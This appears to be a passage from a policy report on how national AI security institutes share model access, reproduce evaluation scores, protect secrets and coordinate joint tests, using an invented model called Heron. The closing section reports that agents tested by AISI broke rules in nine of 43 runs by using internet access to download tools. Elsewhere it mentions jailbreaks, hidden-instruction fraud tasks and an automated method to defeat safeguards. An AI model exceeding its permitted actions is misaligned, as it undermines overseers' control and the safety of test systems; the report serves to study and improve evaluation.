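Excluding AISI also deprives Americans of useful evidence. Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. According to Ticong, Anthropic has said that government researchers' findings led it to change its safeguards. AISI can still test a model after release, but by then people are already using it with whatever weaknesses the earlier tests missed. In June, after both governments had tested the model, Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that alarmed the White House. Another competent team is worth having even when the home government tests well.

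The other complaint is that the institute depends on developers' goodwill. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. He said this before Politico reported the White House request, and the article noted that withholding one model might be a one-off decision. The American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain had brought the trouble on itself by regulating online speech. His remark supports Newton-Rex's point, because if access to models can depend on an unrelated argument about speech, Britain can't count on having it.

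British legislation would solve only part of this problem. In August Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a legal duty, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A legal duty would help if a developer preferred not to cooperate. But if the US government had ordered the developer to withhold Heron, the developer would have to break one country's law or keep Heron off the British market. British officials would therefore still need an agreement with Washington.

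### What Britain and Canada agreed in October

Two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their AI institutes that dates from May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will regularly exchange information on what frontier models can do, emerging risks, evaluation methods and best practice. They will also improve how they share information and, where appropriate, will send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will work to make their approaches to standards compatible and choose priorities for common international standards.

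The wording on joint work is much weaker, committing the governments only to "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities". The announcement gives no dates, budget or number of staff, and it does not mention access to models or accepting each other's results. If the US government again asked developers to withhold their models, the partnership would not give either institute a way to get them.

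Sharing only methods could still be useful. A Canadian specialist who spent six months at AISI would learn things about elicitation that are hard to put in a manual. Governments could also use the Five Eyes channels to warn each other about a model they aren't allowed to share. If CAISI found that Heron could exploit a common type of hospital server, it could tell its partners which servers to fix.

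### Giving the home government a fixed head start

The official reason for the September request supports delaying allies' access more than denying it. Once American agencies have repaired the weaknesses that a model exposed, they gain little from keeping allies away from it. A fair version of national priority would therefore set a time limit. CAISI could test Heron alone for the first two of the six weeks before release, and AISI and Japan's institute could test it during the other four. If the US government needed longer, it could extend its exclusive period a week at a time and delay the release by the same amount, so that its allies would still have four weeks. Meanwhile, it would warn them about flaws in any software they also used.

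Rasser proposes an American agency that could run such a system. Congress would create it to review the security of frontier models, give it proper emergency powers and protect it from capture by industry. The proposal includes a path to mutual recognition with allies. Published rules would also help developers, who in 2026 had to guess whether a request was really optional.

Sharing only methods is enough for open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that CAISI tests, because any institute can download them and run the agreed tasks on the day of release. For closed models, allies can't run even a good test until the developer, or the developer's government, grants access. Countries should still share methods, since doing so takes few resources and doesn't depend on access to the models. But a country that wants to know about Heron before its hospitals face it also needs a promise of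 access, or at least of a warning, by a set date.

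## Do institutes in different countries get the same result?

If Britain and Japan were promised access to Heron, they could both test it before its release. But they could use each other's results only if their institutes would get roughly the same score for the same model.

Every way of sharing tests depends on whether different institutes get the same result. Under mutual recognition, a second institute might rerun a fifth of the tasks, but it can't tell a mistake from ordinary variation unless it knows how much two competent institutes' results usually differ. Governments that license five private testers need to know whether a low score reflects the model or the firm that tested it. The owners of a joint site would want to compare its scores with those of their own institutes, at least to catch its errors. Countries that share only methods hope that the same method will produce the same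 result in each country.

### Variation within and between laboratories

Measurement specialists distinguish repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test on the same thing with the same method, equipment and staff. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories measure the same thing by the same method. Most AI models choose their words partly at random, so AISI would get slightly different scores if it gave Heron the same tasks twice. Differences in the Japanese institute's setup, such as an older version of the testing software or a slower server, would add to the variation.

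Under ISO 5725, the international standard on this subject, the two kinds of variation add up:

σ_R² = σ_r² + σ_L²

σ_r² is the variance within a laboratory, σ_L² is the variance between laboratories, and σ_R² is the sum of the two. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from their average.

Suppose repeated runs at one institute have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the institutes' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 4. The standard deviation of a single score from any institute is then √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 points. If two institutes each tested Heron once, their scores would be within about 12 points of each other 95% of the time (1.96 × √2 × 4.5).

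Averaging ten runs at each institute would barely help, because it reduces only the variance within each laboratory. The total variance would fall from 20 to 0.4 + 16 = 16.4, and the standard deviation from 4.5 points to about 4. Two institutes could therefore use a lot of computing on reruns and still disagree, and they would need to find out what they are doing differently to get the same result.

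### Telling a real gap from chance

Institutes may also use different tasks. Suppose each draws its own 200 tasks at random from a large pool, and Heron scores 62% in Britain and 54% in Japan. The standard error of the 8-point gap is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 200), or about 4.9 points. The 95% range for the gap, about −2 to 18 points, includes zero, so the random choice of tasks could explain the whole difference.

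If each institute used 2,000 tasks and got the same scores, the standard error would be about 1.6 points and the range would be 5 to 11. Chance would no longer be a plausible explanation, which would mean Britain and Japan had tested Heron differently. They couldn't work out from the scores how their tests differed or which of them was right.

Two institutes could learn more from fewer tasks by using the same ones. With separate samples, one institute may happen to draw more of the hard tasks. Using the same tasks removes that element of chance, but the results then need a paired comparison, based on the tasks where the two institutes' results differed.

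Suppose both institutes use the same 200 tasks, and Heron passes 124 in Britain and 108 in Japan, which gives the same scores as before, 62% and 54%. Heron passed 104 of the tasks in both places, 20 only in Britain and 4 only in Japan. If each of those 24 tasks had been as likely to be passed only in Britain as only in Japan, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 650 comparisons. The gap is almost certainly real, and the two teams can look for its cause by reading the 24 pairs of transcripts together.

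The totals alone would not have shown this. If Heron had passed 50 tasks only in Britain and 34 only in Japan, the gap would still be 8 points, but a split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten.

### Three joint tests

The Network's members have run three joint testing exercises, mostly on open-weight models. They focused more on whether their testing methods worked than on how safe the models were.

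| Test | Models | Languages | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Up to 14 | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks | Singapore for all languages; Japan and Australia for one each |
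| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models acting as agents | 9 | 156 per language | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
| July 2025, hacking | Two unnamed open-weight models | Not varied | 119, with ten attempts at each | Britain, the EU, Australia |

The February test also had a cybersecurity strand, which Britain led.

### One model, three scores

The pilot in late 2024 comes closest to the invented case of Britain and Japan. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, American, British and Singaporean teams all tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams first showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight.

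On GSM8K, Singapore's institute measured a score of 89.9%, Britain's measured 94.8% and the American institute measured 96.4%. The test has 1,319 questions, so the standard error of each score is less than one point. The 6.5-point gap between Singapore and the United States was far too large to be due to chance.

The teams exchanged their code, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their programs for picking out the model's final answer worked differently, and they had set different limits on how much text the model could write while reasoning. A model that reaches the limit before giving its answer gets no credit, however good its reasoning. After the teams corrected the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, almost the same as the American score.

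It is encouraging that the teams found and fixed the problem within a project of about two months. It is also a warning that the problem arose among three well-qualified institutes using a public model and a simple benchmark with one right answer per question. If Singapore had sent the others only its score, they could not have found the error. Britain's score remained 1.6 points below the American one, a gap of about two standard errors if the samples had been separate. Because all three teams used the same questions, a paired comparison would have been a better way to judge whether the gap was due to chance.

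On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The test uses an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gives): F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Team | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
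|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| Britain | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| United States | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The American team had spent more time trying to improve the model's performance, so its result was closer to the most the model could do, while the British result was closer to what someone might get from a simple request. No team had made a mistake. The teams discussed reporting a range of scores across different prompts, which would give other governments much more information than any one of the three numbers. They also discussed registering their plans before testing so that they would agree on such choices in advance.

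Only the American team ran the third benchmark, which covered general knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but all the examples of reasoning the team had given it were in English. Members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

### People and machines disagree about the answers

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but it is much harder to decide whether a model has given too much help with tax evasion, particularly in ten languages. In the second joint test, the institutes used another AI model as a judge and then had people check its decisions.

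In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that the judge and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages. Japanese had the most disagreement, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%. Disagreements most often arose when the tested model began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. The judge tended to accept the warning as enough.

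A judge can agree with human annotators on most responses and still miss most of the unacceptable ones. On 400 Japanese prompts, the annotators found 30 of one model's responses unacceptable. The judge caught only 11 of these, but it agreed with the annotators on all 370 acceptable responses, so its overall agreement rate was 95%. An institute that relied on the judge would report that 2.75% of the responses were unacceptable, while an institute that used people would report 7.5% from the same transcripts.

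The judge missed 40 of the other model's 81 unacceptable responses, so its approvals were unreliable in this sample. It never rejected a response that the annotators had accepted. Institutes could still use such a judge to find some of the unacceptable responses quickly, as long as people checked a sample of those it approved.

People are not a perfect standard either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and sometimes a reviewer changed their judgement when they saw the same response again. French and English annotators read two very similar answers about disabling copyright protection, but only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. A single native speaker did all the Telugu annotation, so some of the apparent disagreement with the judge may reflect that person's habits.

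Two institutes could follow the same instructions and still measure different things, because translation and local law can also change the task. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means only "copy". Another prompt treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyright violation. The Canadian annotators pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a model that supplied the text there would be doing nothing wrong.

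Japan and Australia each repeated the tests in one language, using the same settings on slightly different computing systems. These repeats were the part of the exercise best suited to measuring reproducibility, but the main findings do not compare Japan's and Australia's scores with Singapore's. The results for most languages come from a single run. The teams ran three trials in English and two in Japanese, and judged them consistent enough to continue.

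### Agents are harder to score

The third test, in July 2025, covered agents, which are AI models that plan and use tools to carry out a task. Singapore led the part on fraud and data leaks. An agent might get an instruction to find a fake passport, or an innocent request to read a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulated.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports far more disagreement over scoring than in the previous test. One judge model disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the averages as about 23% and 28%. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

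The judges and the annotators had more reasons to disagree. When an agent started on a fraudulent request and then paused to ask a question, the annotators counted this as a failure because the agent had begun to help, while some judges passed it because the fraud was incomplete. People also disagreed about whether some tasks were harmful at all, such as sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, although both were stricter in Mandarin.

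A model could also score as safer because it is less competent. In the tasks about data leaks, one model passed 8 percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that analysed the Farsi results suspected that the model was worse at following the hidden Farsi instructions, because it often failed to use its tools in that language. The team expected the model to become less safe in Farsi as it got better at the language. Another institute could reproduce the score exactly and still be wrong to conclude that the safeguards worked better in Farsi.

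Each language had only 156 tasks and a single run, so small differences in pass rate could easily be due to chance. At a pass rate of 46%, the average for the better of the two models, the standard error is about 4 points, while a gap of 2 points is only about three tasks.

### How much the settings matter

Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia used the hacking strand to test which settings change an agent's score. They gave two models 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. Each institute first ran the same basic test to check that the set-ups were consistent, then changed one setting at a time.

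The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. In one set of runs, the stronger model, Model E, solved about 68% of the Intercode puzzles and roughly 10% of the Cybench ones. Two institutes that used different hacking benchmarks would learn very little by comparing their overall scores. Changing the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect. When the agents lost access to one programming tool, they usually did the same work with another.

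Temperature controls how random a model's output is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's changed much less. The testers think this may be because two other settings stopped Model F from choosing very unlikely words. If so, giving two models the same temperature doesn't make them equally random, and an institute that matched its partner's temperature but not these other settings could still get a different score.

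The report's summary attributes the fall to Model F, and UK AISI's shorter account repeats this. The statistical analysis and the charts attribute it to Model E, so the two names are probably swapped in the summary. A government that read only the summary would have drawn the wrong conclusion about each model. South Korea varied temperature from 0 to 1 in the fraud and data-leak tasks and found no significant effect, so how much temperature matters also depends on the task.

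Uncertainty about the average success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so running ten attempts instead of five added little precision. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same with 39. Counting a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeds would therefore give a much higher score than the average success rate.

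The testers also doubled the amount of text the agents could read and write on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), but this produced almost no extra successes. Model E often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, while Model F tended to stop early. Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could hide the abilities of better models, which make more productive use of extra tokens. This matters more now because leading models can work on a task for much longer than those of 2025.

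Some failures had little to do with the models. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or services that did not respond, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts at Intercode and 13% of Model E's. In one puzzle, the agent could not download a file that the testers could open in a web browser. In another, four of the ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py". If Japan's institute had corrected the name and AISI had not, the two could have got different results for the same model.

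### What the Network has agreed

Members drew on this experience when they published eight points of agreement in February 2026. According to AISI's summary, evaluators should set clear objectives, decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They should check the quality of their results even when resources are short, for example by reading transcripts. They should also report each evaluation separately, state how uncertain the results are, make the main findings understandable to policymakers, and consider different languages and cultures.

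Each of these eight rules would have helped somewhere in the joint tests, but they leave evaluators a lot of freedom. None specifies how to extract an answer or how much text to allow, so Singapore and the United States could both have followed all eight in 2024 and still got different scores in mathematics.

The members also listed five open questions: whether every evaluation should start from a risk model (a theory of how the ability under test could lead to real harm), what evaluators should prioritise, what information they should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete AI system instead of the model alone. Institutes have since published their own answers to some of these. According to AISI, Singapore's institute recommends testing complete systems in realistic environments and scoring the results with a combination of fixed rules, AI judges and people.

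Members of the Network completed more detailed guidance in July 2026, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), which separates how testers produce a model's answers from how they score them. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and the same judge, but prompts and settings can sometimes differ because a prompt that suits one model may bring out much less of another's ability. Testers who adjust their prompts as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

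NAAIMES also tells evaluators to compare an automated judge's decisions with human decisions on a representative sample. In the Japanese case, a sample of 20 responses would probably have contained only one or two unacceptable ones, too few to show that the judge missed most unacceptable responses. Institutes should add responses that the judge is likely to get wrong, and report separately how many unacceptable responses it catches.

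Another recommendation is to work out in advance how many test items are needed. If Britain and Japan drew separate samples, each would need about 600 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 62% and 54%. Cybench has 40 tasks. Institutes that rely on small sets of difficult tasks therefore have a strong reason to use the same tasks and make paired comparisons.

The guidance covers automated tests that already exist, mostly of what models can do. It does not cover how to build new tests or interpret the results, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, or uplift studies. It also excludes tests of agents, such as Heron's hacking evaluation, although NAAIMES notes that many of the same practices apply and refers readers to other guidance. Members planned to give agents particular attention next.

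Until then, Britain and Japan could each test Heron in two ways. In the first, they would use identical tasks, prompts, software and limits, so any gap between their scores would show how well they can reproduce each other's results. In the second, each team would use its own methods to get the best performance it could. A difference in the second test would still be useful. If Heron completed ten tasks for Japan's team that it had failed for the British team, and the transcripts showed no cheating or faulty scoring, both governments would know that Heron could do those tasks.

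### Who ran the tests

A country can check a result much more thoroughly if it can run the model itself. Adan and colleagues examined which institutes had run the models themselves in the joint tests. They compiled 29 records of institutes' roles, covering all ten members in the first two exercises and nine in the third, which the United States did not join.

In every exercise, institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in the third. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three.

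Kenya's role grew during 2025. In February its staff checked and analysed responses in Kiswahili, and by July they had also written ten tasks of their own on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the framework for scoring them. Canada had a similar role. Its staff translated prompts, annotated responses and analysed results. Canada is a rich country, so money alone does not explain how the work was divided.

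Adan and colleagues also point out that automated scoring in the third exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute had the expertise to spot errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring tools. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, is not a member of the Network. The study cannot show that this division of work caused the errors, and a judge model might do badly in these languages regardless of who ran it.

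Reports may describe the lead institutes' work more fully than everyone else's, and the pilot report names only its three leads, so other institutes may have had roles that nobody documented. Canada and Kenya may also have chosen to concentrate on languages and analysis, which would be a reasonable way to divide the work.

It matters for reproducibility that each institute runs the models itself. All ten institutes could run one open-weight model five times on the same 200 tasks, without discussing their results until everyone had finished. The spread among each institute's five runs would give the variance within laboratories, σ_r². The variance among the ten institutes' averages would equal σ_L² + σ_r²/5, where σ_L² is the variance between laboratories, so the institutes could subtract σ_r²/5 to find σ_L². If the averages had a variance of 16.8 and the runs within each institute a variance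 of 4, the variance between laboratories would be 16.8 − 0.8 = 16.

The exercise would give governments an estimate of how far apart two institutes' scores for a model like Heron are likely to be when both test it honestly. They would need to repeat it for different kinds of test, since agreement on school mathematics is weak evidence of agreement on hacking. Kenya and Canada would also learn whether they could reproduce Singapore's and Britain's results on their own equipment, which they cannot learn by annotating someone else's transcripts.

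## Testing a model without exposing its secrets

Repeating a test of Heron before its release is riskier than repeating a test of an open-weight model. If Britain and Japan got different scores, they would have to exchange questions, transcripts and details of their access to find out why, and each exchange would expose confidential material to more people.

### Four secrets and who pays for a leak

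The developer wants to protect Heron's weights and its training methods. A competitor that obtained them would save much of the cost of the research. Criminals who obtained the weights could run Heron on their own computers without its safeguards, which would harm the public as well as the company. Testers sometimes ask for smaller disclosures, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word and make measurements more precise. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a tester can also use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design.

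The tester also has to keep its questions secret. A developer that saw the 100 hacking tasks could train its next model to refuse only those tasks, and the institute would wrongly report that the model was safe. That report would mislead every government that relied on the test, and specialists would have to write a new one. The AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours building its first sets of tests.

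Findings can also be dangerous. Anyone with a transcript of Heron breaking into a hospital network could use it to repeat the attack, and criminals would learn even from a one-line summary that the attack is worth attempting. Hospitals and their patients would bear most of the harm, at least until the software's maker fixed the flaw.

Governments can also use classified knowledge to write tasks or mark answers, which AISI counts among the advantages of testing by the state. If a marking scheme gave most of its points for one step in making a weapon, anyone who read it would learn which step the government's experts consider hardest. A leak could help a weapon maker and expose the source of the intelligence. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that joint tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons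 could reveal such information to a partner. The paper is about rivals such as the United States and China, but allies also keep secrets from one another.

### What testers and developers can see

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, the tester sends questions and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log-probabilities. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, and lets the tester retrain the model. Deeper access makes a tester less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also gives the tester more information that could leak. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a model with a sudden jump in ability might need white-box access.

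Where a test runs matters as much as the level of access, because it determines how much of the tester's work the developer can see.

| Arrangement | What the tester sees | What the developer sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries | The model's answers | Every question | The developer learns the test |
| Remote queries with safeguards removed | Answers that filters would normally block | Every question | A stolen login opens an unprotected model |
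| Developer's site | Internal records and tools, perhaps the weights | Most of what the tester does on company equipment | The tester may be unable to publish its evidence |
| Government secure site | A copy of the model | Only what the government passes on | The developer must trust the government with its weights |
| Protected hardware | Scores, or scores and answers | Scores | Someone may break the hardware or misuse the program |

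Remote queries protect the weights well, but Heron's 3,000 test runs would all pass through the developer's servers. The developer could promise not to keep records of them, though the institute could not easily check.

Removing a model's safeguards makes the tester's login much more valuable to a thief. GajShield, a security company, describes a theft from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Attackers stole an API key, a password that lets software use a model, and used up AI credits worth about $600,000. The key was on a personally managed server without METR's usual controls. METR suspects that the attackers found the server by searching public records of new websites for words related to AI. If the key had given access to a version of Heron without safeguards, the attackers could have used the model to cause harm far more serious than the lost credits.

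*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks of outside testing, including stolen logins, model theft, tampering, accidental exposure and access that continues after the test has ended. The Google-supported study, from a London defence institute, recommends giving each tester only the access it needs, for a limited time. It covers private evaluators, but the same precautions would suit a government institute.

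A tester at the developer's site can see far more, but may not be able to publish what they find. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic kept the right to require that certain sensitive findings be redacted.

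Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't weigh it themselves.

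Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The two assessments covered different questions, so the contrast may have little to do with the level of access. Still, a British official who relied on the November assessment would have to trust METR's judgement much as EASA once trusted the FAA's.

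The four-company pilot also put competitors' secrets in one organisation. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator can unintentionally carry ideas from one company to another. To limit this, METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and restricts which of its staff know what.

A secure government site gives the tester most of the control. The institute runs a copy of Heron on classified computers, with classified questions, and chooses what to tell the developer. The developer then has to worry about its weights. A wind tunnel promises to keep each customer's information private from other customers, but that promise wouldn't reassure the developer, because the site's owners themselves want the results. The developer may also learn too little to fix any problems the tests find.

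The US National Nuclear Security Administration partly solved this problem in 2025. It could not give Anthropic classified knowledge about weapons, so it drew up a list of warning signs that the company's engineers were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that distinguished worrying questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy with 96% accuracy in early tests. Britain could similarly share a simplified marking scheme with its allies while keeping the underlying intelligence secret.

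### A private test on a private model

Protected hardware could let Japan's institute test Heron without either side handing over its secret. An ordinary computer has to decrypt data before working on it, so whoever controls the machine can read it. As Mithril Security's *How we protect your data* explains, confidential computing protects data during the computation as well, inside an isolated part of the machine called a secure enclave. A test would run like this:

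1. The developer and the institute agree on a program to run the test and on what it may release at the end. Both sides read its code.
2. The host loads the program into the enclave. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the code, which would change if anyone altered a single character, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Engineers call this attestation.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it read.
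4. The developer encrypts Heron's weights, and the institute encrypts its questions, so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program puts the questions to Heron, scores the answers, releases the agreed results and erases everything else.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. Mithril Security acknowledges that users of its product also need reviews of the code. A carelessly written program might include pieces of the weights in an error message, or accept a fake "model" that copies out the institute's questions. The Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, addresses a similar worry. Bucknall and colleagues note that the country being flown over can inspect the aircraft beforehand to make sure it carries only the agreed sensors.

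Supporters hope this technique will lead to deeper tests. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) point out in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that even METR, CAISI and AISI get access that varies and can be insufficient. They wrote for a company that sells confidential computing, but the argument is reasonable, since a developer has less reason to refuse a test that can't expose its weights.

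The trials so far have been small. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with Anthropic and AISI that used harmless stand-ins for the secret model and questions. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built a prototype called Attestable Audits and used it to run standard benchmarks on Llama-3.1, whose weights are public. Both trials showed that the steps work, but neither had to protect a valuable secret. Also in 2025, Anthropic and the security company Irregular published design principles for systems that hide users' questions, the model's weights or both. Such systems are meant for everyday use of AI, but an evaluation would need the same protection.

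Charnock and colleagues say that the tools still need to handle large computations more efficiently, and that secure enclaves require everyone to be online at once. Heron's hacking test would be especially awkward because the imitation hospital network would also have to run inside the protected system. Otherwise, the developer could learn the tasks by watching the commands Heron sent to an outside machine.

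Releasing only a score would also hide mistakes. The American, British and Singaporean teams found the faults in their 2024 mathematics test by reading transcripts together. The program could encrypt Heron's transcripts so that only the Japanese institute could read them, which would reveal no more about the model than remote queries do. But then the developer couldn't check the evidence against its own model, and would have to trust the institute about a bad result.

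The hardware can fail as well. In October 2025 American university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors using physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000. A dishonest host could use such keys to forge an attestation and collect the questions. Until manufacturers solve this, the institute shouldn't send classified questions to an enclave in the developer's own data centre. A neutral building guarded by both sides would protect the questions better but cost more.

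### Which institutes should receive what

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with the rest of the Network. They would ask whether a piece of information is proprietary or sensitive, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or harm national security. If both answers are no, they would share it. If either is a clear yes, they would keep it from the Network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. They would decide uncertain cases individually.

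| Rule | Information |
|---|---|
| Share with the whole Network by default | Standards for testing and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, results after a model's release, unfinished research, forecasts of risks and abilities |
| Share only with highly trusted partners | Results before release, access to unreleased models, weights and other company secrets, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

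Institutes have gone further than the first rule requires. Besides Inspect, AISI has made public the Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, and a newer tool for tracking what an agent did during a test. AISI says members of the Network also demonstrated tools to one another in Seoul in July.

They have also been fairly open with their case-by-case findings. AISI has published its findings on several named models' hacking abilities, and it released a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. In February 2026 it described an automated way to defeat the best-defended AI systems. A May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute covers research findings. But AISI said in 2024 that it could not publish all its results because they often contained sensitive material.

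So far, very few "highly trusted partners" have received the most sensitive material, and they have mostly been British or American. In 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to share access to models, and they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave Britain's AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in 2026, AISI was the only non-American body with access to judge its safety, according to CEPA.

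Thurnherr's scheme therefore describes current practice well, but it assumes that institutes hold the information and can choose who gets it. The American request in September to withhold new models showed that a developer's government can make that choice before an institute has anything to share. Thurnherr expects the scheme to need frequent changes, for example if institutes gain the power to compel companies to share information.

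The scheme would also work better if it set dates for reviewing its restrictions. When a tester first discovers Heron's successful attack on a hospital server, the transcript belongs with the most restricted information. Once the hospitals have installed a fix, other institutes could learn a lot from it at little risk. Classified knowledge stays sensitive for longer, and some of it should never leave the country that holds it.

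### The chance of at least one leak

Thurnherr warns that a leak becomes more likely as more organisations receive a secret. If each of n institutes has an independent chance p of leaking the secret before Heron's release, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Institutes with the secret | p = 0.5% | p = 2% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 9.8% |
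| 5 | 2.5% | 9.6% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 18.3% | 40.1% |

Nobody knows the value of p, so the table only shows how the risk grows. Ten careful institutes with p at 0.5% are about as safe as two or three ordinary ones with p at 2%. Governments that want to share widely should spend money on their partners' security before they send anything.

Institutes are unlikely to be equally careful. If nine each have a 0.5% chance of a leak and the tenth has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^9 × 0.9, or about 14%. Without the tenth institute, it would be 4.4%. The tenth could still take part by sending its staff to use the secret at a safer institute instead of keeping a copy.

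Leak risks are not independent when several institutes share a weakness. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw in shared software exposes all ten institutes, and each also has its own 1% chance of a leak. Each institute's total risk is still about 2%, but the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^11, or about 10.5%, compared with 18.3% if the risks were independent. That is better if all ten hold the same secret, since one leak is enough to lose it. But if each holds its own set of questions, the shared flaw raises the chance of losing all ten sets at once from almost zero to at least 1%.

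### AISI's incident and the safeguards it added

The unauthorised actions during AISI's cyber tests came from a weakness that other testers probably shared, so another institute testing the same models could easily have had the same trouble. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), open internet access and disabled safeguards were common in evaluations of frontier models. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved.

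The behaviour began on 25 July 2026 and continued until 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the tests within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for monitoring this kind of test as it ran. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unauthorised actions.

In several runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible without breaking the rules, which partly explains why agents broke them. Some agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions. None of them escaped from the sandbox, the sealed environment that separated them from AISI's other systems. They used the internet connection that AISI had given them to download tools.

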